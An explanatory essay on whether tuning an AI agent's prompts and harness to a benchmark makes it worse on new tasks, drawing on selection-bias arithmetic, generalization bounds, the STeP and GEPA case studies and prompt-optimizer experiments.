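# Does tuning an agent's prompts to a benchmark weaken it on new real-world tasks?

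## What it means to tune an agent to a benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser and reading the results before choosing the next step. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for judging success. When an agent scores badly, its developer can often raise the score by rewriting the prompts and software around the model, without retraining the model itself. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on a single benchmark between versions of this surrounding software, with the model held fixed.

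A company choosing an agent to analyse its sales data cares about the agent's score on a few dozen public exercises only as a sign of how well it will analyse that data. It is uncertain whether the score is still a useful sign after developers have raised it by tuning. People tend to confuse the question of whether the improvement carries over to new tasks with the question of whether tuning makes the agent worse at new tasks than it was before.

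### One small task

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) gives the example of an analyst who hands an agent a database of home sales and asks how a swimming pool affects a property's value. The agent might begin by writing a line of code to open the table and list its columns. It reads the output, notices that the pool column is blank for many homes, decides how to handle the gaps, and runs a calculation. The obvious calculation, subtracting the average price of homes without pools from the average price of homes with them, probably overstates the effect, since homes with pools tend to be bigger and in richer neighbourhoods. A competent agent adjusts for size and location before reporting an answer.

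An agent combines a model, which does the reasoning, with a harness, which supplies the rest: the prompt that tells the model how to behave, the tool that runs its code, the memory of earlier steps, any checks on the answer, and the logic that decides when to stop. Many developers call the harness a "scaffold". Practitioners use these terms loosely, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to sort them out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together.

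To become a benchmark task, the pool question needs a grader, a procedure that marks the result. The grader might accept any estimate within five per cent of a reference figure. Language models can behave differently from run to run, so the agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Careful testers therefore run each task several times.

Suppose the agent fails a task because it dropped every home with a blank in the pool column, where a blank meant "no pool". The developer reads the record of the run, sees the mistake and adds a sentence to the prompt. That sentence could be "in the home-sales table, a blank under pool means no pool", "treat blanks as no", or "before dropping rows, find out what a blank means". Each fixes the task and raises the benchmark score by the same amount, so you can't tell from the score which one the developer added. On the next company's data, the first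 sentence does nothing, the second causes errors wherever a blank means that nobody recorded the answer, and the third probably helps.

Benchmark tuning is any change to an agent's prompts or harness that a developer keeps because it raised a benchmark score. The model's weights do not change. Development tasks are the tasks whose results guide these changes. Held-out tasks are tasks that play no part in building, revising or choosing the agent.

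### By hand, by search, by another model

People still do most of this tuning by hand. Lee and colleagues describe practitioners who try a small number of designs, inspecting failures and adjusting a rule of thumb each time. Development sets can also be small, and Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Someone tuning by hand cannot try many variants, but they read the tasks and can write what they learn directly into the prompt. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting (fitting the agent to the particular test tasks) a more serious problem for agents than test questions leaking into a model's training data. They note that in the extreme case, a lookup table of answers would score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

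An algorithm can also search over prompts. Kapoor and colleagues ran one such search with DSPy, a framework for building language-model programs and optimizing their prompts. They used HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The search ran the agent on 50 questions and saved the successful runs as worked examples. It then assembled 16 candidate programs with different selections of up to eight examples, scored them on another 50 questions, and kept the one with the best score, without checking why its examples helped. Other optimizers, such as OPRO and GEPA, have a language model propose new wording based on earlier scores or written feedback on earlier attempts.

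The most ambitious approach is to give another model control of the entire harness. In Meta-Harness, a system built by Lee and colleagues, a coding agent gets a folder with the source code, scores and full run records of every harness tried so far. It chooses which files to read (a median of 82 per round in the most demanding setting), guesses at the cause of the failures, and writes a new harness. The system scores the new harness, adds the results to the folder and repeats the process. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The agent can change anything from the wording of a prompt to the logic that controls memory.

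Not all researchers set tasks aside for the final test. Kapoor and colleagues tested their DSPy prompts on 200 questions not used in the search. Lee and colleagues kept separate test sets for text classification and mathematics, but on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 hard command-line tasks, they used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They call this standard practice and say the benchmark is so small and expensive to run that splitting it would have weakened the search. To guard against overfitting, they read the winning code and scanned it for text copied from particular tasks. They also argue that overfitting is easier to see in code than in a model's weights, because anyone who reads the code can see a hard-coded answer. That is true of crude cases, but an instruction like "treat blanks as no" contains no text from any task, so the scan would miss it.

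### A gain that does not travel, and a tuning that does harm

The weak claim against benchmark tuning is that it improves an agent's performance on the development tasks but not on new ones. The strong claim is that the tuned agent does worse on new tasks than the untuned one. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) raises both possibilities, warning that an optimizer with enough search budget and a fixed set of tasks can raise the score "without improving (or while actively harming)" performance on other tasks.

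The developer should restore the old prompt if the strong claim holds. If only the weak claim holds, the developer can ship the tuned agent without losing accuracy, though the money spent on tuning was wasted and the benchmark score is misleading.

The strong claim also needs more explanation, because it requires the added material to do harm. A rule can do harm if it is right for the development tasks but wrong elsewhere, like the blanket rule about blanks. The added material can also do harm by making the prompt too long. In *SteP*, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) put instructions and examples for a range of web tasks in one prompt, and compared a version capped at 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one capped at 8,000. The longer prompt raised average success from 20% to 23%, but success fell on some types of task, including one type of shopping task where it went from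 60% to 40%. They attributed the losses to the model's difficulty in paying attention to so much text. Each type contained only about three to five tasks, so a fall of that size is a single task, and I would treat it only as an illustration.

Kapoor and colleagues saw something similar on HotPotQA. DSPy's standard formatting instructions raised Llama-3-70B's success rate from 44.8% to 52.7% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 43.6% to 37.7%. Extra instructions can therefore hurt performance, though neither comparison involves moving to new kinds of task.

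### The adaptation gap

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, give a formula that keeps the quantities apart. Write $H_0$ for the harness before tuning and $H_1$ for the harness after it. Write $J_{\text{dev}}(H)$ for the average score that harness $H$ earns on the development tasks and $J_{\text{test}}(H)$ for its average on the held-out tasks, with the same model throughout. The adaptation gap is

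$$G = \left[J_{\text{dev}}(H_1) - J_{\text{dev}}(H_0)\right] - \left[J_{\text{test}}(H_1) - J_{\text{test}}(H_0)\right].$$

The first bracket is the gain on the development tasks. The second is the transfer, the change in success on held-out tasks, which were not used for tuning. The formula needs four measurements, and people often skip the two for the untuned agent. Without them, a tuned agent that scores 70% on development tasks and 58% on held-out ones seems to have lost 12 points to overfitting, when part of that difference may be due to the held-out tasks being harder.

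*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examines a related question about the range of tasks an optimized harness can solve, namely whether the benefit persists, disappears or reverses. The invented percentage scores below show how such outcomes look in the formula.

| Outcome | Development tasks, before and after | Held-out tasks, before and after | Development gain | Transfer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
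| Shrunken gain | 50 → 70 | 48 → 58 | +20 | +10 | 10 |
| Vanished gain | 50 → 70 | 48 → 48 | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reversed gain | 50 → 70 | 48 → 42 | +20 | −6 | 26 |
| Small gain, reversed | 50 → 54 | 48 → 42 | +4 | −6 | 10 |

When the gain shrinks, the improvement on the benchmark is twice the improvement on new tasks, but the developer should still keep the tuned agent. The weak claim holds in full when the gain vanishes, and the strong claim holds when it reverses. The top and bottom rows both have a gap of 10 points but call for opposite decisions. A positive gap alone therefore does not establish that tuning did harm, and this applies to the mean gap of 5.62 points that Lehmann and Vahdati measured on a set of puzzle games. The tuned agent is worse on new tasks only if the gap is larger than the development gain, meaning that the transfer is negative.

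Averages can also hide differences in which tasks each agent solves. Suppose the gain from tuning disappears on 50 held-out tasks, and the tuned and untuned agents each solve 24. They may solve the same 24, or the tuned agent may solve six that the untuned agent misses (rescues) and miss six that the untuned agent solves (breakages). In the second case, a user whose work resembles the six breakages is worse off with the tuned agent, even though the averages are equal.

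### How different should the held-out tasks be?

A "new task" can mean another question about the same home-sales table or a job in a field the developer never considered. Kapoor and colleagues sort benchmarks into four levels by how general an agent each is meant to measure. They argue that the more general the agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the ones developers can see. They then checked 17 agent benchmarks against this principle.

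| Level | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task, under unchanging conditions | More samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task, under conditions that may change | Samples of a different kind | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in a field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
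| Fully general | Tasks in many fields | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

For the pool question, a distribution-specific test would use more sales from the same database. A task-specific test would repeat the question with another city's records, which would have different column names and a different convention for blanks. A domain-general test would require a different kind of analysis, perhaps a forecast of hospital admissions, and a fully general test would use a task outside data analysis. Holding out some rows of the home-sales table is useful, but a developer learns very little from it about how well the agent would forecast hospital admissions.

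Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though a stated intention to create a suitable held-out set counted as having one. Seven had no held-out set and no announced plan for one. Several others had unsuitable held-out sets. ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a simulated home, reserves unseen rooms but draws its test tasks from the same six types of chore as its training tasks. WebShop, which tests online shopping, passed because its developers also tried their agent on real sites such as Amazon. The classification involves some guesswork, because many benchmark papers do not specify how general an agent is meant to be, and Kapoor and colleagues inferred this from how each paper presented its benchmark. The journal version, *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), extends the survey to 33 benchmarks and reports similar results. Eight had suitable held-out sets, including three of the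 18 domain-general benchmarks.

### STeP on WebArena

WebArena, one of the eight domain-general benchmarks in the 2024 survey, had no held-out set. Its 812 tasks run on working copies of sites such as GitLab, Reddit and an online shop. *WebArena* (2023) explains that live sites change unpredictably, which would spoil comparisons between agents over time. But because the copies never change, an agent loses nothing by relying on their details.

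In mid-2024 STeP, an agent by Sodhi and colleagues, led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. (Their paper reports 33.5%, on 804 of the tasks, against 14.9% for the best earlier agent built on GPT-4.) STeP has a library of 14 short prompts, called policies, each for one kind of chore, such as finding a customer or searching past orders. One policy can call another and resume when the other finishes. Sodhi and colleagues decided which policies to write by grouping the benchmark's own task types that required similar actions. The 14 policies cover at least 50 of WebArena's 170 task types.

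Some of the instructions written for STeP contain knowledge of particular sites. On the Reddit copy, the agent is instructed to reach a user's profile by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address. The shopping policy has the agent sort products by adding a code to the web address, and the map policy includes a warning that the map's search box cannot handle the abbreviation "CMU". Other instructions in the same prompts would suit almost any site, such as noting each page already checked and working out sums one step at a time. STeP's score comes from tuning that mixes both kinds of instruction, and the proportion cannot be determined from the score.

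Kapoor and colleagues call the profile rule brittle. If the site moved its profiles to a different address, the agent would go to a page that no longer existed. Sites do change. *SKILL.nb* (2026) compares three versions of GitLab. In the oldest, an agent has to click on the number of commits (saved changes) to see a project's history, while the two later versions have a History button, each in a different place. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests web agents on several versions of the same sites. In its online shop, pages have an average of 4.4 to 34.7 interactive elements, depending on the version.

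Kapoor and colleagues add that small risks compound, because an agent may call policies dozens of times in one task. If each call had an independent 2% chance of failing, a task with thirty calls would succeed only about 55% of the time. This seems overstated for STeP, which averaged about ten actions per task on WebArena. Ten such calls would all succeed 82% of the time. Independence is also a poor assumption, since a changed address breaks the same policy on every call and doesn't affect the others.

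Kapoor and colleagues write that STeP's design choices make sense for its purpose, which was to build reusable policies for fixed tasks known in advance, and they do not accuse its developers of cheating. An airline that wants to automate bookings on its own website knows the tasks and controls the site, so it makes sense to write the site's quirks into the prompt. STeP's developers, Sodhi and colleagues, list among their limitations that someone has to identify the common subtasks and write new policies for every new domain. Kapoor and colleagues object when another developer reads 35.8% on a leaderboard and takes it for the success rate of a web agent on real-world tasks. The figure was also flawed because the log files marked some failed tasks as successes, including one in which the agent correctly reported that the site's posting limit had stopped it from posting.

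Kapoor and colleagues say the accuracy of agents like SteP would be "drastically lower" on entirely new sites, because none of the hard-coded policies would work. They based this on the text of the policies and did not test it. The closest test is in the SteP paper, where Sodhi and colleagues ran their method ten times on each of three live airline sites, with worked examples from only JetBlue's. They report that it generalized to the other two sites, while a single flat prompt did not. But that test used different policies, written for booking flights, so it is only weak evidence of how the WebArena policies would do on new sites.

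Even if the prediction is right, it supports only the weak claim. STeP could still click, type and scroll on a site where its policies were useless, and might do about as well as the same model with no policies. Or the policies might make it do worse by sending it to addresses that don't exist. Finding out would require running both versions on sites new to both.

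## What statistical theory predicts

An agent's benchmark score can rise even when none of the developer's edits has improved the agent. Scores vary by chance, so when a developer tries many versions and keeps the one that scores highest, its score is usually partly luck. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate selection bias. Its size depends mainly on how many tasks the benchmark has and how many versions the developer tries.

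### The best of twenty noisy scores

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of an agent and runs each once on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2. Suppose too that the edits make no difference, so that every version would solve 70% of all tasks of this kind. With only 89 tasks, each version's score scatters around 70% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{89}} \approx 0.049,$$

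or about 4.9 points. If the 20 scores were independent, the highest would lie on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, which is about nine points. The developer would report 79% for an agent that solves 70%. With 60 versions, the number in a typical Meta-Harness run, the excess would be about 11 points.

On new tasks the winner solves 70%, the same as the untuned agent, so the gain from luck disappears but the agent is no worse. Luck can also hide harm from the edits. If each of the 20 edits lowered the true success rate to 65%, the best of them would still score about 74% on the benchmark on average. It would usually beat the untuned agent there, so the developer would ship it.

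The nine-point estimate is probably too high for a real search, because the versions all face the same tasks. If the 89 tasks happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help one version overtake another. Only tasks that some versions pass and others fail can separate their scores. Two versions that each solve 70% of tasks and fail independently would get the same result on 58% of them, and versions that differ by a sentence or two should do so more often.

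Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured agreement among 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. Pairs of classifiers agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. If the 20 agents also agreed on 85% of tasks, the winner's excess would fall from nine points to a little over five. Random variation between runs lowers agreement, which raises the excess, but averaging several runs of each task removes much of this effect.

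### A guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

Nine points is an average, and a developer may prefer a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that a score on $N$ independent tasks misses the true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}$. For $K$ candidates, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most $K$ times as large, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out. Setting this total equal to a small failure probability $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

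$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/d)}{2N}}.$$

With probability at least $1-d$, every candidate's true success rate lies within $\varepsilon$ of its score. The margins below are for $d = 0.05$.

| Candidates | Margin with 89 tasks | Margin with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±14.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| 20 | ±19.4 points | ±1.8 points |
| 60 | ±20.9 points | ±2.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±31.4 points | ±3.0 points |

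The guarantee depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of candidates, which enters only through a logarithm. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand examples, which leaves little cause for concern if nobody looks at the results while designing the candidates. Terminal-Bench 2 has about a hundredth as many, so the guarantee is very loose even for a single agent.

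The formula also assumes that the developer fixes all the candidates before seeing any results. Optimizers like GEPA and Meta-Harness violate this assumption because they write each new candidate based on how the earlier ones scored. One fix is to let $K$ count every prompt the optimizer could have written, because that list does not depend on the results.

The repair makes the bound useless for long prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^L$ prompts of $L$ tokens, so $\ln K$ is about $10.8L$. For a 100-token prompt, roughly a short paragraph, the margin on 89 tasks is 247 percentage points. A success rate lies between 0 and 100%, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules out no possible rate. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 54,000 tasks. For a 4,000-token prompt, like the shorter of the two that Sodhi and colleagues compared, it would take more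 than two million.

A vacuous bound is no evidence that long prompts overfit. It only means that this way of counting cannot rule overfitting out.

### Bounds that favour likely prompts

Counting every prompt equally puts a sensible instruction on the same footing as a string of random tokens. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a PAC-Bayes bound instead. In a bound of this type, each candidate gets a probability before anyone sees the data, and the margin is narrower for candidates with a higher probability. Akinwande and colleagues take the probabilities from a language model. If the model gives a prompt $\theta$ the probability $P(\theta)$, then with probability at least $1-d$ the prompt's true error rate exceeds its error rate on $n$ examples by no more than

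$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\theta) + \ln(n/d) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

In the earlier count, each token added 10.8 to the numerator, but a token that is easy for the language model to predict might add only 2.

They tested the bound on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it against short texts, one for each class. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, the bound guaranteed an error rate below 31.9%, and the measured rate was 25.6%. When the bound counted all prompts equally, it guaranteed only 44.8%. They also ran a greedy search, which builds a prompt by trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that most improves training accuracy. When they replaced some training labels with random ones, accuracy fell on both the training and test images. The search could not find prompts that memorized the random labels, which is good evidence that short prompts for an image classifier can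 overfit only to a limited extent.

The results are worse with little data. When the search had only 20 images for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures, it found prompts with 2% error on those images and 13.8% on the test set. The bound on test error was 63%, which is loose but not vacuous. The bound also requires that CLIP never trained on the images used to choose the prompts, which Akinwande and colleagues could not check. Similarly, a language model may have trained on the public benchmark used to tune its prompts.

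Agent benchmarks are smaller still, and agent prompts are longer. At two units per token, a 100-token prompt tuned on 89 tasks has a margin of more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, likewise find that this approach gives vacuous bounds below about 1,000 examples. To tighten the bound, they first show the language model a sentence describing the task, which makes prompts suited to the task more probable. They tested this on classifying online comments as hate speech, using at most 160 examples per prompt. For the prompt "Is this hate speech?", they could guarantee with 90% confidence that the error rate was below 47%, compared with a measured rate of 11%.

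Their results include a small test of tuning itself. A prompt optimized only for accuracy became a long definition of hate speech. Its error rate on the training examples was 8.7%, compared with 17.5% to 20% for a plain handwritten question. Nearly all of this improvement disappeared on the test set, where the error rates were 14.1% and 14.5%, though the tuned prompt was no worse than the handwritten one. The test covered one task with few examples, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

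Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that even sharper mathematics could not show that long prompts are safe for every model and every kind of task. A hard prompt is made of ordinary tokens rather than vectors learned by training. They show that the margin for prompts of up to $L$ tokens is proportional to $\sqrt{L/N}$, so the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and that this requirement is unavoidable in the worst case. With 89 tasks and a vocabulary of 50,000, their theorem implies that a prompt of 36 tokens can be long enough for success on the development tasks to exceed success on all tasks by 90 points.

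Their proof constructs a model in which every possible set of development tasks has its own prompt, which retrieves stored answers for that set only. Nobody builds agents this way, so the theorem shows what can happen but not how often. The closest practical case is a prompt that grows by collecting notes on particular tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, organized as lessons from individual development tasks. The agent then scored slightly below the untuned one on a larger set of tasks (54.5% against 56.8%).

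### What happened to reused test sets

In principle, tuning to a fixed test set can greatly raise a score without improving performance on new data. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a competition leaderboard in which a contestant submits many random guesses at a list of yes-or-no labels, keeps the submissions that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote is no better than chance on new data, but after $k$ submissions scored on $n$ labels, its leaderboard score exceeds chance by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

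Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant learns nothing from small fluctuations. Under the Ladder, the worst-case error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. But when they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced nearly the same ranking, so the contestants had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who keep only clear improvements are effectively applying the Ladder's rule themselves.

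An agent developer could adopt the same rule. One version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the old and new candidates' scores. If two versions of an agent get different results on 15% of 89 tasks, the margin is about four percentage points, or nearly four tasks. A developer who accepts an edit because it fixed a single task doesn't have the protection this margin provides.

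Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and gains on the old images carried over in full to the new ones. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's lead therefore grew from 26.4 points to 28.2, which makes the adaptation gap between the two models slightly negative. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were a little harder for every model and that a decade of tuning to the old ones is an unlikely cause of the drop.

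A weakness of that study is that the new images may differ subtly from the old ones. Kaggle avoids this problem by randomly splitting each test set into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two parts across 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Where they found signs of overfitting, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

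The exceptions are closer to what agent developers face. One competition had a public test set of 90 examples, almost exactly the size of Terminal-Bench 2. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A benchmark with hundreds of questions about a handful of datasets has the same weakness, since an agent tuned to the quirks of those datasets gains on many questions at once. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these competitions as proof of overfitting, because small test sets are also noisy. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

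More recent work on hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, is also fairly reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no overtuning, its term for overfitting caused by the search for good settings, in about 60% of the searches it examined. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing among 30 settings on the test set with choosing on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on all five benchmarks, but often by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data happened to be split. The models' rankings changed little when all of them were tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues warn that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one that was not. A developer makes this kind of comparison when comparing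 a tuned agent's benchmark score with the untuned agent's.

There are two further reasons to expect agents to overfit more than this record suggests. A prompt can contain a rule that matters for only one task, whereas a hyperparameter such as the learning rate affects a model's behaviour on every example. A harness optimizer may also read a full log of every failure, while a Kaggle contestant saw only one overall score per submission.

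### When the new tasks differ in kind

All of these guarantees assume that the new tasks come from the same source as the development tasks. For the pool question, they would cover more questions drawn at random from the same collection, but not questions about another company's database, however many development tasks there were. Under distribution shift, a gain on the development tasks may grow, disappear or reverse, and the developer cannot use sampling theory to predict which will happen.

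Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, a paper on improving coding agents, derive two identities that help to locate the trouble. The first concerns a single change to a harness. Imagine running an agent twice on the same task with the same random choices, once with the change and once without. The two runs are identical until the change first acts, for example by inserting a reminder. If it never acts, the outcome is the same. The average effect of the change on success is therefore

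$$\Delta = a \times v,$$

where $a$ is the share of runs in which the change acts and $v$ is the average difference it makes to success in those runs. Both can differ between the development tasks and the new ones. Adding and subtracting $a_{\text{new}}v_{\text{dev}}$ splits the difference in effect into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{dev}} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{dev}})\,v_{\text{dev}} + a_{\text{new}}\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{dev}}).$$

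The first part is how much more or less often the change affects the agent than before, and the second is how much more or less it helps when it does. The three sentences that a developer might add after the agent mishandled blanks in the pool column illustrate both parts. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that each sentence affects the agent only when it has to interpret a blank.

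| Added sentence | Effect on development tasks | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "In the home-sales table, a blank under pool means no pool" | 20% × 50 points = +10 | 0% of runs, so 0 |
| "Treat blanks as no" | 20% × 50 points = +10 | 20% × −15 points = −3 |
| "Before dropping rows, find out what a blank means" | 20% × 50 points = +10 | 20% × 30 points = +6 |

The first sentence has no effect on the new tasks, while the second still affects as many runs as before but now does harm. A narrow rule is therefore safer than a broad one when both are wrong for the new tasks. A change that affects 5% of runs can raise or lower the success rate by at most five percentage points.

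That protection requires the harness to add the text only when it applies. An instruction that is always in the prompt reaches every run and may distract the model even on tables with no blanks, so Xia and colleagues set $a$ to one for such guidance. The effects of several changes also can't be added up, because each change alters the situation in which the next one acts.

### Rescues and breakages

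The second identity compares whole agents. Let $p$ be the untuned agent's success rate on the new tasks. Let $r$ be the share of its failures that the tuned agent turns into successes, and $q$ the share of its successes that the tuned agent turns into failures. Rescues can come only from the fraction $1-p$ that the untuned agent fails, and breakages only from the fraction $p$ that it solves, so

$$\text{net gain} = (1-p)\,r - p\,q.$$

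The tuned agent is better overall only if

$$q < \frac{1-p}{p}\,r.$$

In one of Xia and colleagues' experiments, the untuned agent succeeded on 73.2% of runs on a benchmark of programming tasks. With $p = 0.732$, the condition becomes $q < 0.37r$. A tuned agent that rescues 30% of the failures therefore improves overall only if it breaks less than about 11% of the successes. In 1,000 runs, it would rescue about 80 of the 268 failures, and breaking 80 of the 732 successes would cancel that gain. The largest possible gain is 26.8 points, which would require rescuing every failure and breaking no successes.

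Measured values of $r$ and $q$ partly reflect chance. An unchanged agent run twice will pass some tasks only on the first run (breakages) and others only on the second (rescues). These cancel on average, so the unchanged agent is at break-even. A count of breakages therefore shows damage from tuning only if it exceeds what a rerun would produce.

The break-even point gets stricter as the untuned agent gets better. At $p = 0.5$, tuning breaks even if it breaks successes at the same rate as it rescues failures, but at $p = 0.9$ it can break them at only a ninth of that rate. A change in task difficulty alone can therefore turn a gain into a loss. Suppose tuning rescues 30% of failures ($r = 0.3$) and breaks 10% of successes ($q = 0.1$) on all tasks. It then adds ten points on a hard benchmark where the untuned agent solves half the tasks, but lowers the score by six points on routine work where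 the untuned agent solves 90%.

Developers who tune on failures can easily miss this. Anthropic sensibly suggests starting with tasks drawn from real failures to find out what is going wrong, but on a set of only such tasks, $p$ is close to zero. The developer will see rescues, some of them due to luck on the second attempt, and almost no breakages, because the set contains hardly any tasks the untuned agent could solve.

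## Experiments that tune only the prompt

Statistical theory can't settle whether a tuned prompt will help, do nothing or do harm on new tasks, so this has to be tested by experiment. The simplest experiments change only an agent's prompt and keep its tools, memory and control logic fixed. Nearly all of them use questions that a model answers in one reply, or in a short fixed series of replies, because running thousands of such questions takes little compute.

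### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a widely used prompt optimizer. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state its goal as finding the prompts $\Pi$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mu\left(\Phi(x;\Pi),\,m\right)\right],$$

the expected score $\mu$ of a system $\Phi$ on a task $x$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, where $m$ is whatever the grader needs, such as the right answer. The development tasks are a sample from $\mathcal{T}$. Tasks of another kind don't enter the formula, so a prompt that does badly on them can still be optimal.

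The developer supplies a starting prompt, the development tasks, a grader and a budget of rollouts. A rollout, as *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) defines it, is one evaluation of the system under a candidate prompt. GEPA splits the development tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, scores the starting prompt on the validation set, and then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool of those kept so far.
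2. It runs that prompt on a few tasks from the feedback set and saves the full record of each run, with the score and any comments from the grader.
3. It shows all this to a language model, which works out what in the prompt caused the failures and writes a new version.
4. It runs the new version on the same few tasks and discards it unless the score improves.
5. It scores a surviving version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

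When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to the first step, picking a prompt. GEPA considers every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on all tasks, and favours those that lead on many. The prompt it picks therefore doesn't always have the best average score. Agrawal and colleagues argue that keeping a variety of prompts stops the search from getting stuck and helps the result generalize.

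The grader's comments carry much more information than a score. On the home-sales question, a comment might read "estimate 40% too high; the reference figure adjusts for house size". The model that rewrites the prompt could turn that into sound advice about confounding or write the reference figure into the prompt.

Step 4 can easily accept a rewrite that is no better than the original prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, ran GEPA with three tasks at this step. If the old and new prompts each pass any given task half the time, the new one will still score higher on three tasks about a third of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The validation set is then needed to screen out these rewrites, but in their experiments it had only 12 to 30 examples. On some benchmarks, GEPA's validation score rose to the top of the range while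 its test score stayed well below it. They attribute this to the small validation set, which they chose deliberately, rather than to GEPA itself.

For HotPotQA, GEPA expanded a one-line prompt to about a page. The prompt asks for a second search query after the system has searched once and summarized what it found. It originally read, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Most of GEPA's version is advice that would suit any two-step search, such as looking for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. It also contains an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which presumably came from one of the development questions.

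### New questions from the same benchmark

Agrawal and colleagues tested the prompt optimizer GEPA on held-out questions from the benchmarks that supplied its development tasks. They report an aggregate gain of 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, an older optimizer that searches over instructions and worked examples together.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, got much less encouraging results with six other optimizers. They gave each optimizer 20 questions from a benchmark, let it try about 100 prompts, and scored the best one on 100 held-out questions. They ran each optimizer three times on each of four benchmarks, for 72 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of those runs, the tuned prompt scored below the untuned one. They then repeated the experiment on a cheaper model, Amazon's Nova Lite.

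| Benchmark | Untuned score (Haiku) | Tuned scores, six methods (Haiku) | Methods that beat the untuned prompt: Haiku | Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 69.3 to 74.8 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 81.4 to 83.5 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 65.1 to 69.6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 74.7 to 76.6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

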